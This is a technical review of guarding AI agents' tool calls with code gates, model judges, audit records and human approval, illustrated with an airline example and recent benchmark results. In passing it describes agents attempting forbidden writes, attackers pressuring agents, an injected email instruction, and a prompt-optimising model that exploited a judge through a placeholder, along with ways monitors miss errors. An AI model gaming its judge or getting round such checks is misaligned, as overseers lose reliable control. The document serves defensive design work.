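| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark score | 0 | 9 |

The gpt-4.1-mini judge approved all 11 forbidden writes when it was given the shortened transcripts from the main experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, caught every forbidden write when it had the policy, but it also rejected most of the correct runs.

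The two-fact rule needs no model. It compares whether the task called for a write with whether one happened:

| | A write happened | No write happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write expected | Pass | Fail: missing action |
| No write expected | Fail: forbidden write | Pass |

The rule caught all 11 cases largely because Im counted a forbidden write only where an unexpected write had happened. On a harder test, the 53 runs in which the annotators judged the decision about writing to be wrong for any reason, the rule caught 24. Most of the runs it missed did need a write, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. For example, the rule would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong passenger's reservation, as long as the task called for a cancellation.

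The rule also depends on somebody knowing whether to expect a write. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That works for questions about baggage allowances, which should never change a record, but not for cancellation requests, because JK9O19 qualifies at 3 p.m. and no longer does at 7 p.m. Deciding whether to expect a write for a cancellation request means applying the cancellation policy, which is what the gate is meant to do. A tester can supply the answer in advance for a fixed set of tasks, so the rule is better suited to testing than to live use.

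### Rules and model verifiers on newer agents

The studies by Reddy and colleagues and by Im suggest that, on these airline tasks, agents regularly attempt forbidden writes and a precise rule that reads the database can turn some of the resulting failures into successes. Adding a verifier doesn't guarantee improvement, particularly if it lacks the facts it needs. Both studies found the faults in their checks by examining individual rejections, and the overall success rates would not have revealed those faults.

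The two studies can't show whether deterministic rules are better than model verifiers, because they also differ in agents, scoring and the information available to the checks. A fair comparison would give both kinds of check the same complete records. Yu and colleagues came close to this with their rebuilt judge, and found no significant difference in task success except when the judge used a small local model.

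*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer agents. In its simulated shop, a customer uses a cover story and persistent pressure to get something the policy forbids, such as a gift card sent to an unapproved address. One defence, Tool-Guard, runs deterministic checks on the call, the database and earlier tool results. The other, Policy-Guard, is a language model that also reads the full conversation. A run fails if the agent makes a forbidden call or doesn't complete the permitted part of the request.

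An agent that refuses everything would resist every attack, so Hashemi Rad and colleagues also calculate a combined score that weights each safe refusal by the agent's success on related legitimate requests.

| Agent | Failures under attack: no defence / rules / model | Combined score: no defence / rules / model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% / 26.7% / 25.3% | 66.4% / 67.8% / 63.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.0% / 29.4% / 30.7% | 57.2% / 66.0% / 56.9% |
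| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% / 27.4% / 26.4% | 59.7% / 69.2% / 60.1% |

Across all six agents, the rules reduced failures by 8.4 points on average and the model by 9.4. The rules raised the combined score more, by 8.6 points compared with 2.0 for the model, because they interfered less with legitimate requests. Neither defence was close to sufficient, since about 30% of attacks still caused a failure. The rules also can't detect a violation that appears only in the conversation. The 153 attacks consist of 17 scenarios with nine sets of names and records each, so they are less varied than 153 separate scenarios would be. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference between no defence and the rules is about three runs.

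Other recent tests also show that rules can stop forbidden calls, but the effects on task success vary. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that the written rules forbade. With the guard, they made none, and task success didn't change significantly when its rejections came with explanations.

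Soteria, He and colleagues' own system, achieved much larger gains. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52% when it had no guard. But Soteria also gives the agent a plan that a program has checked against the rules, so the gate isn't the only change. When they added the gate after the other components, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 38% to 62%, while the share completed with or without one stayed at 62%. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, and used the same rules to count violations, so the absence of violations isn't an independent finding.

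Davidovich and colleagues tested more recent agents, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but restricted them through the operating system rather than with gates on tool calls. Under the strictest policy, the share of tasks solved fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points for all 12 agents, and their average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks that the policy made impossible could account for up to 7.9 points of each drop. Part of the rest came from agents that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution after the system blocked an action.

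As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of deterministic tool-call gates with GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 as the agent. These models may attempt fewer forbidden writes, which would reduce the possible gain from gates, or recover better from rejections, which would increase it. A developer can easily estimate the first effect by having the gates log which calls they would reject without blocking them, but measuring recovery requires runs in which the gates do reject calls.

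## Errors that pass every deterministic check

A gate compares a proposed call with conditions that somebody wrote, using records that somebody keeps. The airline agent can satisfy every gate and still make a serious mistake, for any of six reasons:

| Cause | Example at the airline | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted but wrong content | The customer wants a flight for their daughter, and the agent books it for their son, who is also in the profile | A comparison with the request |
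| Omission | At 5:30 p.m., the customer asks to cancel JK9O19. The agent answers a baggage question and ends the conversation, and the right to cancel expires at 6 p.m. | A check when the conversation ends |
| A rule that needs interpretation | Asked to confirm a booking, the customer says "I suppose so" | A model or a person |
| A false fact in the records | An import error moves JK9O19's booking date to 15 May, so the gate allows a cancellation on 16 May | A second, independent record |
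| A harmful combination of allowed steps | On 16 May, the agent upgrades JK9O19 to business class and then cancels it, which the policy allows for business tickets | A rule that uses the booking's history |
| A rule that misstates the policy | The gate counts the 24 hours from the last change to the booking, so adding a bag restarts the clock | Test cases written from the policy |

More code would solve some of these problems. For example, a gate that stores the original fare would stop the upgrade trick, but someone has to anticipate the trick first. Over half of the retail violations that got past NOMOS involved clauses for which its compiler had produced no rule.

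Wrong content is harder to catch, because even a complete policy doesn't specify which passenger the customer meant. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's writes with both code and a second model. In a labelled set of 260 airline writes, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those failed none of the questions the system had derived from the policy. Repeating a run may not expose such mistakes, since an agent can make the same one every time.

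### What a monitor can enforce

Omissions are difficult for a mathematical reason. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed monitors that see only a program's past steps and can only halt it. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. Formally, `P` is a safety property if every run `σ` that violates it has a finite beginning `τ` that no continuation can repair:

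`σ ∉ P  ⇒  for some finite beginning τ of σ, τρ ∉ P for every continuation ρ`

To enforce a property, the monitor must halt every bad run at some point. At that point it has observed only the beginning of the run, so it would also halt every other run that begins the same way. If any of those runs could have been valid, the monitor has blocked a valid run. It can therefore halt only when no valid continuation remains, which is the definition above.

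A requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "carry out every valid cancellation request", is a liveness property. Halting the agent can't enforce this requirement, because a halted agent carries out no requests. An agent that never calls a tool would also fail it, even though that agent passes every rule about forbidden calls.

A 6 p.m. deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because a violation becomes final at that time. A monitor with a clock can then detect the violation but can't prevent it by halting the agent, since the deadline still passes.

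Monitors that can edit the run are more powerful. In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker analysed monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. The airline gate already suppresses actions when it drops a forbidden call and lets the agent continue. A monitor can also delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

Suppose every payment must eventually lead to a ticket. When the agent proposes the payment, the monitor holds it. If the agent then proposes issuing the ticket, the monitor releases both actions. If the run ends first, the monitor never releases the payment, so the customer isn't charged without getting a ticket. A monitor that can only halt the run can't enforce this rule, because the ticket might still come after the payment.

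Delaying an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. If the agent needs a payment reference to issue the ticket, the payment and the ticketing have to go into one transaction. Inserting an action requires a rule that determines exactly what is missing. The in-car checker has such a rule for choosing which windows to close, but no rule could identify which child the customer meant.

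### AllPath: different verifiers for different failures

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) groups the checks on a trading agent by the failures each can catch. The agent has run since August 2026 on a brokerage account with simulated money and live prices. Code monitors the prices and carries out written strategies, such as selling a share if it falls below $170. Each night, a language model reviews the day and proposes changes to the strategies.

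The system has three kinds of verifier:

- Code limits the size and number of orders. It applies a change to a strategy only if the file is the same as when the model read it. It also stops the model from changing who has to approve trades or whether a strategy is active.
- The model looks for faults in the strategies during its nightly review, using tools that can read data but not trade.
- The operator judges whether a proposal makes sense.

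Over seven and a half weeks, these verifiers caught different problems. The nightly review found that a limit on the size of a holding was written as `position_weight < 12`. The 12 was a percentage, but the system stores weights as fractions such as 0.2, so the condition was always true and the limit never applied. The rule was valid code, and a model found the mistake by reading it.

The operator rejected two of the model's first six proposals. Both passed every code check and would have bought chip shares near the market price after a rise. The operator thought the rise was temporary and preferred to wait. For the next five weeks, the model's nightly proposals took effect without approval, and the code checks rejected none of the 56. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the model had added, after a median of eight days.

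These figures measure disagreement rather than error. Zhang, who was also the operator, doesn't report the account's returns and notes that a removal doesn't prove a rule wrong. The code rejected no proposals, but it canceled three drafts that newer ones had replaced.

Two incidents are clearer examples of failures that passed every gate. In one, four strategies stayed marked as drafts for days, so the program never watched their prices and their rules for limiting losses couldn't run. Nothing proposed an action, so the gates had nothing to check. In the other, the broker's reply indicated success but contained no order number. The program recorded the orders as submitted and marked five single-use rules as used, although the trades didn't exist.

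The operator found both problems by hand. The fixes were a label on every strategy that the program isn't watching and a check that treats a reply without an order number as an error.

### Giving code the final say over a judge

Developers often add a second model to check what code can't, and must then choose which verdict takes priority. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that the model should advise and code should decide. The evidence is from systems that improve prompts automatically, rather than from live tool calls. In these systems, one model rewrites the instructions for an agent that reviews contracts or code, and a judge assesses the results. The system keeps searching for whatever scores well, so it tends to find and exploit the judge's flaws.

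In an early version, the rewriting model replaced a judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The program could no longer read the judge's output, so it filled in a rating of 3 out of 5 every time. These ratings happened to be slightly closer to the reference scores, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the program adopted the broken instructions.

Wahi's current design has five layers that don't depend on a model's judgement:

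1. A sandbox prevents agents from reading stored answers.
2. Each component has limited powers, so none can both propose and apply a change.
3. Code checks each proposed change, for example by limiting its size and making sure that the output format stays the same.
4. The program keeps some test cases hidden from the models that propose and judge changes.
5. Some test cases have an expected answer that no honest analysis would produce, so a perfect score suggests cheating.

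The third layer determines who has authority. If `M` is the verdict of the code and `T` the verdict of the judge, with 1 meaning approval, the rule is:

`apply the change only if M = 1 and T = 1`

The judge can reject a change that passes the code checks, but it can't approve one that fails them. After applying a change, the program reruns the tests and undoes it if the score falls.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds. In six, both the code and the judge had approved a change that made the results worse, in one case reducing the success rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests exposed these failures, but an airline can't try out a real cancellation and reverse it if the result is bad. The count also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Two other rejections happened because the model's instructions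 allowed three new examples per change while the code allowed one.

Wahi leaves three of eleven observed failure modes open because no deterministic check solves them. In one, a judge ranks trivial faults above serious ones. The judge failed an agent that had found a forbidden three-year contract term, because the agent hadn't also flagged a stray semicolon. Another judge rejected a correct explanation that didn't contain the expected phrase.

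Four rewrites of a judge's scoring guide did not improve the judge's agreement with reference scores for 54 code repositories. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from another model, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

### The Decision Gate's probability threshold

JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act*, asks its second model narrower questions. When the agent proposes a write, code first checks what the records can settle, such as the number of hours since a booking. Then a model called Kev answers fixed questions, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation. Kev gives a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. An answer counts as "no" only if

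`P(yes) ≤ 0.05`

and otherwise as "yes". If Kev estimates a 20% chance that the customer confirmed, JevAct treats the confirmation as given. This threshold avoids most false alarms but misses many errors. On the 260 labelled writes, Kev caught 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and objected to two of the 159 correct ones.

JevAct returns each objection to the agent, which can revise its proposal twice. After that, the next proposal goes ahead without another check, even if the code found a violation earlier. If the checking code crashes, JevAct counts that as no violation. It fails open in both cases and doesn't give code the final authority that Wahi recommends.

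An experiment with GPT-4.1 as the agent separates the parts of the system:

| Check on airline writes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Send every write back once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev | 72.0% |

The code accounts for most of the gain. Adding Kev to it solved only two more of the 50 tasks, which could easily be chance because the agent attempted each task once. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending every write back for a second look improved repeated success as much as the full check did. The share of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for the other two.

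JevAct also checks for omissions. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, the agent guides a customer through repairs, and its main mistake is giving up too early. JevAct needs a definite point at which to look for missing steps, so it waits until the agent tries to transfer the customer to a human or says that nothing more can be done. Kev then compares the conversation with a checklist of repairs, and JevAct sends the agent back if a required step is missing.

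All eight agents tested on telecom improved with JevAct. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.7% of tasks in all three runs with JevAct and 39.5% without it, but JevAct was also checking writes, so this check may not account for the whole gain. The gain didn't appear when a different model played the customer, and the developers had revised the checklist after reviewing results. The developers turned this check off for the airline because in offline tests it flagged 26% of hand-offs in conversations that had otherwise succeeded.

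### Google's plain-language rules

Google's semantic governance policies let a company write its rules for the second model in ordinary English. The feature entered public preview on 29 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), and was still in preview on 23 November, when Pogorelec (2026) reported on it in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*.

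Google Cloud's documentation describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes and sends it to a policy engine, together with the conversation and the company's rules. The engine uses a language model to check whether the call matches what the user asked for and complies with the rules. If either check fails, the agent receives a denial with a reason.

Checking a call against the user's request covers cases that a policy can't. For example, a user asks for a summary of their calendar, and the agent then receives an instruction to send an email. The agent may have permission to send emails, but the policy engine should reject the call because it doesn't match the request. The same check might catch a booking for the wrong child.

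A model is a poor way to enforce some of the company rules that Google suggests. One rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, which code can enforce exactly by comparing two numbers. In the sample log from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, one decision about a refund used 1,859 tokens. A rule's wording can also affect the model's verdict, so Google Cloud advises firm phrasing and exact limits. Plain-language rules make more sense for questions such as whether a customer's message describes a medical emergency.

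According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*, the check doesn't evaluate text-only replies, so it would miss the airline agent's promise of a refund. It also doesn't support streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece. If a developer leaves a model provider's address out of the configuration, calls through that provider get no verdict.

Google Cloud offers a trial mode that logs verdicts without blocking anything. Its documentation explains how to investigate wrong verdicts but doesn't give rates for missed violations or false denials. Faisal reports that Google plans to test the feature on AgentDojo. Until those results appear, a company would have to measure the error rates on its own traffic.

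### The order of the checks

Running the code checks first is cheaper, because the model never has to read calls that the code rejects. VReAct and Wahi's system both do this. In one of Wahi's runs, the code checks cost almost nothing, while one review by the judge took around 10,000 tokens. The choice of model also affects the cost. Kev cost an estimated $0.0017 per airline task, compared with $0.0231 for GPT-4.1 answering the same kind of questions, and the agent solved about as many tasks with either.

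Running the model before the code also makes sense, because the records can change while the model is running. If the agent changes the call after the model flags a problem, the code has to check the new version too. Code checks take so little time that a developer can run them before and after the model.

Whichever check runs first, the developer must still decide whether the model can overrule the code. An override could allow correct actions that the code would block, such as the cabin upgrades blocked by NOMOS's basic economy rule. It would also let a customer or agent persuade the model to approve a forbidden action, and in Im's study most judges approved nearly all the forbidden writes. Correcting the faulty rule is safer than letting a model make exceptions to it.

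We can extend the earlier 50-step example to compare the arrangements. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 writes, 200 of them wrong. As before, the code catches 80% of the wrong writes and blocks 2% of the correct ones. Assume the model has Kev's rates from the 260 labelled writes and its errors are independent of the code's.

| Arrangement | Wrong writes stopped, of 200 | Correct writes blocked, of 9,800 |
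|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 160 | 196 |
| Code and model must both approve | 173 | 317 |
| Model can overrule a rejection by the code | 51 | 2 |

Requiring the model's approval as well as the code's stops 13 more wrong writes but blocks 121 more correct ones. Letting the model overrule the code nearly eliminates false blocks but allows more than two thirds of the errors the code had caught.

These numbers are only a guide. Two false alarms in 159 correct writes are too few to give a precise rate, and Kev's catch rate might be higher or lower for the errors that code misses.

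A developer can limit the extra false blocks by using the model only for decisions that code can't settle and where a mistake would be serious. The program can also ask the customer to confirm an action the model flags, instead of refusing it. If the model flags a booking as possibly being for the wrong child, the agent can read out the passenger's name and ask whether it is correct. After a false alarm, the customer only has to answer one extra question, and the booking can still go ahead.

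## Keeping records and bringing in people

A customer might complain in August that the agent shouldn't have cancelled reservation JK9O19. By then the airline may have changed the rule, and the cancellation will have changed the reservation. To check the gate's verdict, somebody needs a record of everything the verdict depended on.

### A gate record for JK9O19

For the cancellation at 3 p.m. on 15 May, the record might look like this, with invented identifiers:

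```
request:      R-2071 (run 318, step 6)
checked at:   2024-05-15 15:00:00
rule:         cancellation, version 3
call:         cancel_reservation(reservation_id = "JK9O19")
state read:   cabin = basic_economy
              created_at = 2024-05-14 18:00:00
              flights flown = none
verdict:      allow
reason:       24-hour ground met (21 hours since booking)
approval:     customer, at step 5; staff approval not required
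outcome:      executed at 15:00:01, status = cancelled
```

The rule version matters because the airline might shorten the limit to 12 hours in June. A reviewer who ran the current rule in August would get a rejection and wrongly conclude that the gate had failed. The record also stores the values the gate read instead of a link to the reservation, because the reservation could be edited later.

The gate gives its verdict before the action runs, so the program has to record the outcome afterwards. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes three entries with a shared identifier for each irreversible action: the request, the decision with the identity of whoever or whatever made it, and the result. If the program crashes after an approval and the third entry is missing, the operator knows to check whether the action went through.

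Metere's design also stores a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the hash in the next entry. This exposes undisclosed edits, but someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute the hashes that follow.

### What the record proves

Anyone with version 3 of the rule can run it on the stored values and confirm that it returns "allow". This shows that the gate's verdict follows from this rule and input, but not that the rule matches the policy or that the stored values were true.

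The record also can't show that the gate checked every action, because a script that writes directly to the database leaves no gate record. Metere therefore requires a match in both directions:

`actions that took effect ↔ actions logged as approved and executed`

The airline can test this by comparing its gate records with the database's list of changes. Any cancellation missing from the gate records bypassed the gate. The comparison also shows whether the program logged a cancellation that never happened, as when AllPath's trading program recorded orders that didn't exist. The comparison needs a list that the gate's program doesn't write, because otherwise an unlogged action could be missing from both.

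### A case study of gated completion

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) applies a gate to the claim that a whole task is finished. Agents can propose that a task is complete, but a separate verifier decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier checks eleven conditions, such as whether the task has a named owner, enough evidence and up-to-date facts. If any condition is unmet or unclear, it does not accept the claim.

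The verifier can read the work but not change it. If it could repair a faulty result and then approve it, people reading the log could no longer tell checking from repair.

The log contained 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, and 1,791 of them (99.5%) were successes. But nearly all the events came from tests, drills and other non-production activity. Only 17 came from production, where the verifier accepted nine claims and blocked eight.

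Nguyen and Tran also ran a second, rule-based verifier in the background without letting it block anything. Its verdicts show how a high agreement rate can hide a useless alarm:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement, in cases with a comparable final outcome | 1,526 of 1,548 (98.58%) |
| Correct flags, among all cases it would have blocked | 2 of 518 (0.39%) |
| Wrong approvals, among all cases it would have allowed | 0 of 1,526 |

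The first two results use different sets of cases. The second verifier made 516 false blocks but disagreed with the outcome in only 22 of the 1,548 comparable cases. If a false block counts as a disagreement, the agreement rate leaves out at least 494 false blocks. The absence of wrong approvals is also weak evidence, because the verifier should have blocked only two cases. Nguyen and Tran kept the verifier in an advisory role.

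The share of tasks that went through the main gate could not be calculated because the task list and the event log had no reliable link between them, and nobody had defined which tasks were ready for a completion check. Of 69 production tasks, 11 had a verification event, including all four that the log marked as completed. Some of the others may never have reached the stage where a check was due. An airline can avoid this problem by giving every proposed write an identifier that appears in both the gate's log and the database's.

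The records of the eight production blocks give only the generic reason `verify_blocked`, so they don't show which condition failed. Nguyen and Tran suggest adding fields for the failed condition, the type of missing evidence, an unclear owner and outdated facts. They didn't compare the system with an ungated version, so the study provides no evidence that the gate improved the work.

### Certificates that an outsider can check

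To rerun a gate, an auditor needs its code and has to trust that the code does what its developers claim. A proof-carrying certificate reduces the trust needed because it contains a precise statement and a mathematical proof of it, which a small independent program can check.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean's kernel is the small program that checks them. For JK9O19, the certificate could state that the time between the stored booking time and the stored time of the call is at most 24 hours. An auditor would then take two steps:

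1. Run the kernel on the proof.
2. List every assumption the proof uses, and reject the certificate if any of them is undeclared.

The second step is necessary because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The kernel accepts the result, but the gap shows up in the list of assumptions. Neither step requires the language model, its prompt or its random seed.

A certificate can still depend on something that the kernel can't check. The arithmetic for JK9O19 needs no judgement, but a certificate that the customer confirmed the cancellation would depend on how a person or model interpreted the customer's words. Koomullil calls such an assumption an oracle. The certificate has to name it so that the auditor can decide whether to accept it.

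Koomullil tested certificates for agent actions in an isolated file system. The Lean-checked conditions blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden text patterns. They didn't block any legitimate deletions or similar actions. Koomullil attributes the shortfall to incomplete conditions, which the log of missed attacks helped identify.

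For a rule as simple as the airline's, publishing the gate's code and storing its inputs would give an auditor most of the benefit of certificates with much less work. Certificates make more sense when the check is complicated or the auditor has no reason to trust the company's software.

### Which actions need approval

Some decisions need a person before the action takes effect. Metere proposes a rule for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. By default, every irreversible call that the agent makes while using a skill needs approval. Verifying the skill in advance removes some of these requests:

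| Level | Evidence about the skill | Irreversible calls that need individual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer vouches that it stays within a list of permitted actions | Those outside the list |
| Tested | It has also passed adversarial tests in which the log matched the real effects | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that it stays within the list | Those outside the list |

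The operator sets the level before the agent starts, and the agent can't raise it or edit the skill without approval. Metere says in one passage that calls outside the list are refused outright and in another that they are sent for approval, so a developer has to choose. Metere also describes the formal level as an aspiration rather than something available now.

In this design, the program requests approval from a component called a broker, which may be a person, a written policy or a remote service. If the log records only "approved", readers can't tell whether a person looked at the call, so the record should name the person or the policy version.

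The same idea works for the airline. Cancelling JK9O19 is irreversible, but a tested gate can settle the 24-hour ground from the record, so a staff member doesn't have to approve each such cancellation. A person should still decide when:

- the ground for cancelling needs interpretation, such as an insurance claim for illness
- a second model flags a write and the customer's answer doesn't settle the question
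- the gate returns no verdict on a write
- the customer disputes a rejection.

### Too many requests

People who have to approve everything stop reading the requests, so this policy is less safe than it looks. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

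Tests with known bad actions are more informative. The software company Hyrax, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product, so independent replication would be valuable.

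In a separate experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who relied on prompts approved 96 of 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond what they had asked for. In the initial random sample of 94 participants, permission rules that people wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompts did, so an airline shouldn't expect each employee to write safe exceptions to its gates.

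Some people avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

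The earlier example of 10,000 proposed writes, 200 of them wrong, shows what this means for the workload. After the code checks, 9,644 writes remain, including 40 wrong ones. If a person spends 30 seconds on each:

| What the person reviews | Writes to review | Time | Wrong writes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the code allows | 9,644 | 80 hours | 40 |
| Only writes that the second model flags | 134 | 67 minutes | 13 |

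A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the wrong writes in the first arrangement would stop about five. In the second, a reviewer who caught half of the 13 would stop six or seven. The 13.6% rate comes from coding commands and may differ for airline bookings, but the reviewer's attention matters as much as the number of writes they see. The second arrangement also leaves 27 wrong writes unreviewed.

### Making approval meaningful

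Developers can ask for approval less often or make each request easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that request approval once for a whole plan or only when an action would leave a sandbox. Some evidence suggests that people read plans more carefully. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, though they may reject a plan because they want something different. Approving a plan can't replace checking the final call, because the call's arguments may not exist when the plan is approved.

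A request for human approval should describe the effect of the action and the facts behind it. "Cancel JK9O19, basic economy, booked 21 hours ago; the seat will go back on sale" is easier to judge than `cancel_reservation("JK9O19")`. Some systems also let the reviewer edit the action, and the edited version then has to go back through the gate.

A company can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers proposals that contain a material error, and making sure the program blocks the action even if they approve it. The airline could show a cancellation for a basic economy ticket booked 69 hours earlier and count how many reviewers reject it. The paper also recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A two-second approval of a complicated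 insurance claim is a warning sign, but a slow approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read the claim.

### Who may restart a halted agent

Sometimes the program has to stop the agent entirely, for example when a drift score stays above its limit. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, separates temporary halts from persistent ones. The program can recover by itself if the score falls back within a set time. Otherwise, only an authorised person may lift the halt, so that the program can't raise its own limit and continue.

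The person's decision goes into a record with three parts:

```
evidence:   time, cause, drift score, event identifier,
            hashes of the original settings and the trace
decision:   person, resume / deny / recalibrate, reason, scope
signature:  person's digital signature over both parts
```

"Resume" permits one restart within the stated scope, "deny" refuses it, and "recalibrate" allows a change to the settings. At the airline, a duty manager might let the agent resume flight searches while its cancellation tool stays off. The program can't forge the manager's signature, and any change the manager makes to the evidence invalidates it.

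Fernandez tested 200 signed records against nine kinds of tampering, and the software detected every case. For higher-risk decisions, the system can require signatures from several people. When two signatures were required, it rejected all 2,000 attempts to lift a halt with a single stolen key.

These tests check only the signatures. As Fernandez acknowledges, an authorised person can still sign a bad decision, and the record only shows who made it. A stolen key also produces a valid signature in the owner's name. The airline therefore has to decide in advance who may sign, who takes over when that person is away, and which halts need a second signature.

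### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some record-keeping and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses (*Annex III*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, pricing health insurance and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The list doesn't mention travel booking or ordinary customer service, so an agent that only cancels flights wouldn't normally fall under it. High-risk systems also include certain AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

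Human involvement, such as adding a human approver, has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
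| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities and already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For regulated products, the Commission can limit some duties, including those on logging and oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

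*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes into use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It doesn't prescribe a gate record for other systems.

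Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the risk, they must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action.

Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

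Gate records can help with these duties but don't fulfil them alone:

| Duty | How gate records help | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Log events relevant to risk | They show each checked call, its verdict and the reason | Actions that bypass the gate, and harmful replies without a tool call |
| Understand and monitor the system | They show which rules reject calls and how often | Mistakes that no rule covers |
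| Guard against over-reliance | They show approval times and rejection rates | Whether the reviewer understood the request |
| Override or stop the system | They show who intervened and what happened next | A working control that halts the whole agent safely |
| Keep logs for at least six months | They can form part of the log | A retention policy that also meets data protection law |

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is an interpretation of Article 12, whose text doesn't list such events. Still, the gate record could usefully include what the reviewer saw before approving and what they were responsible for checking.
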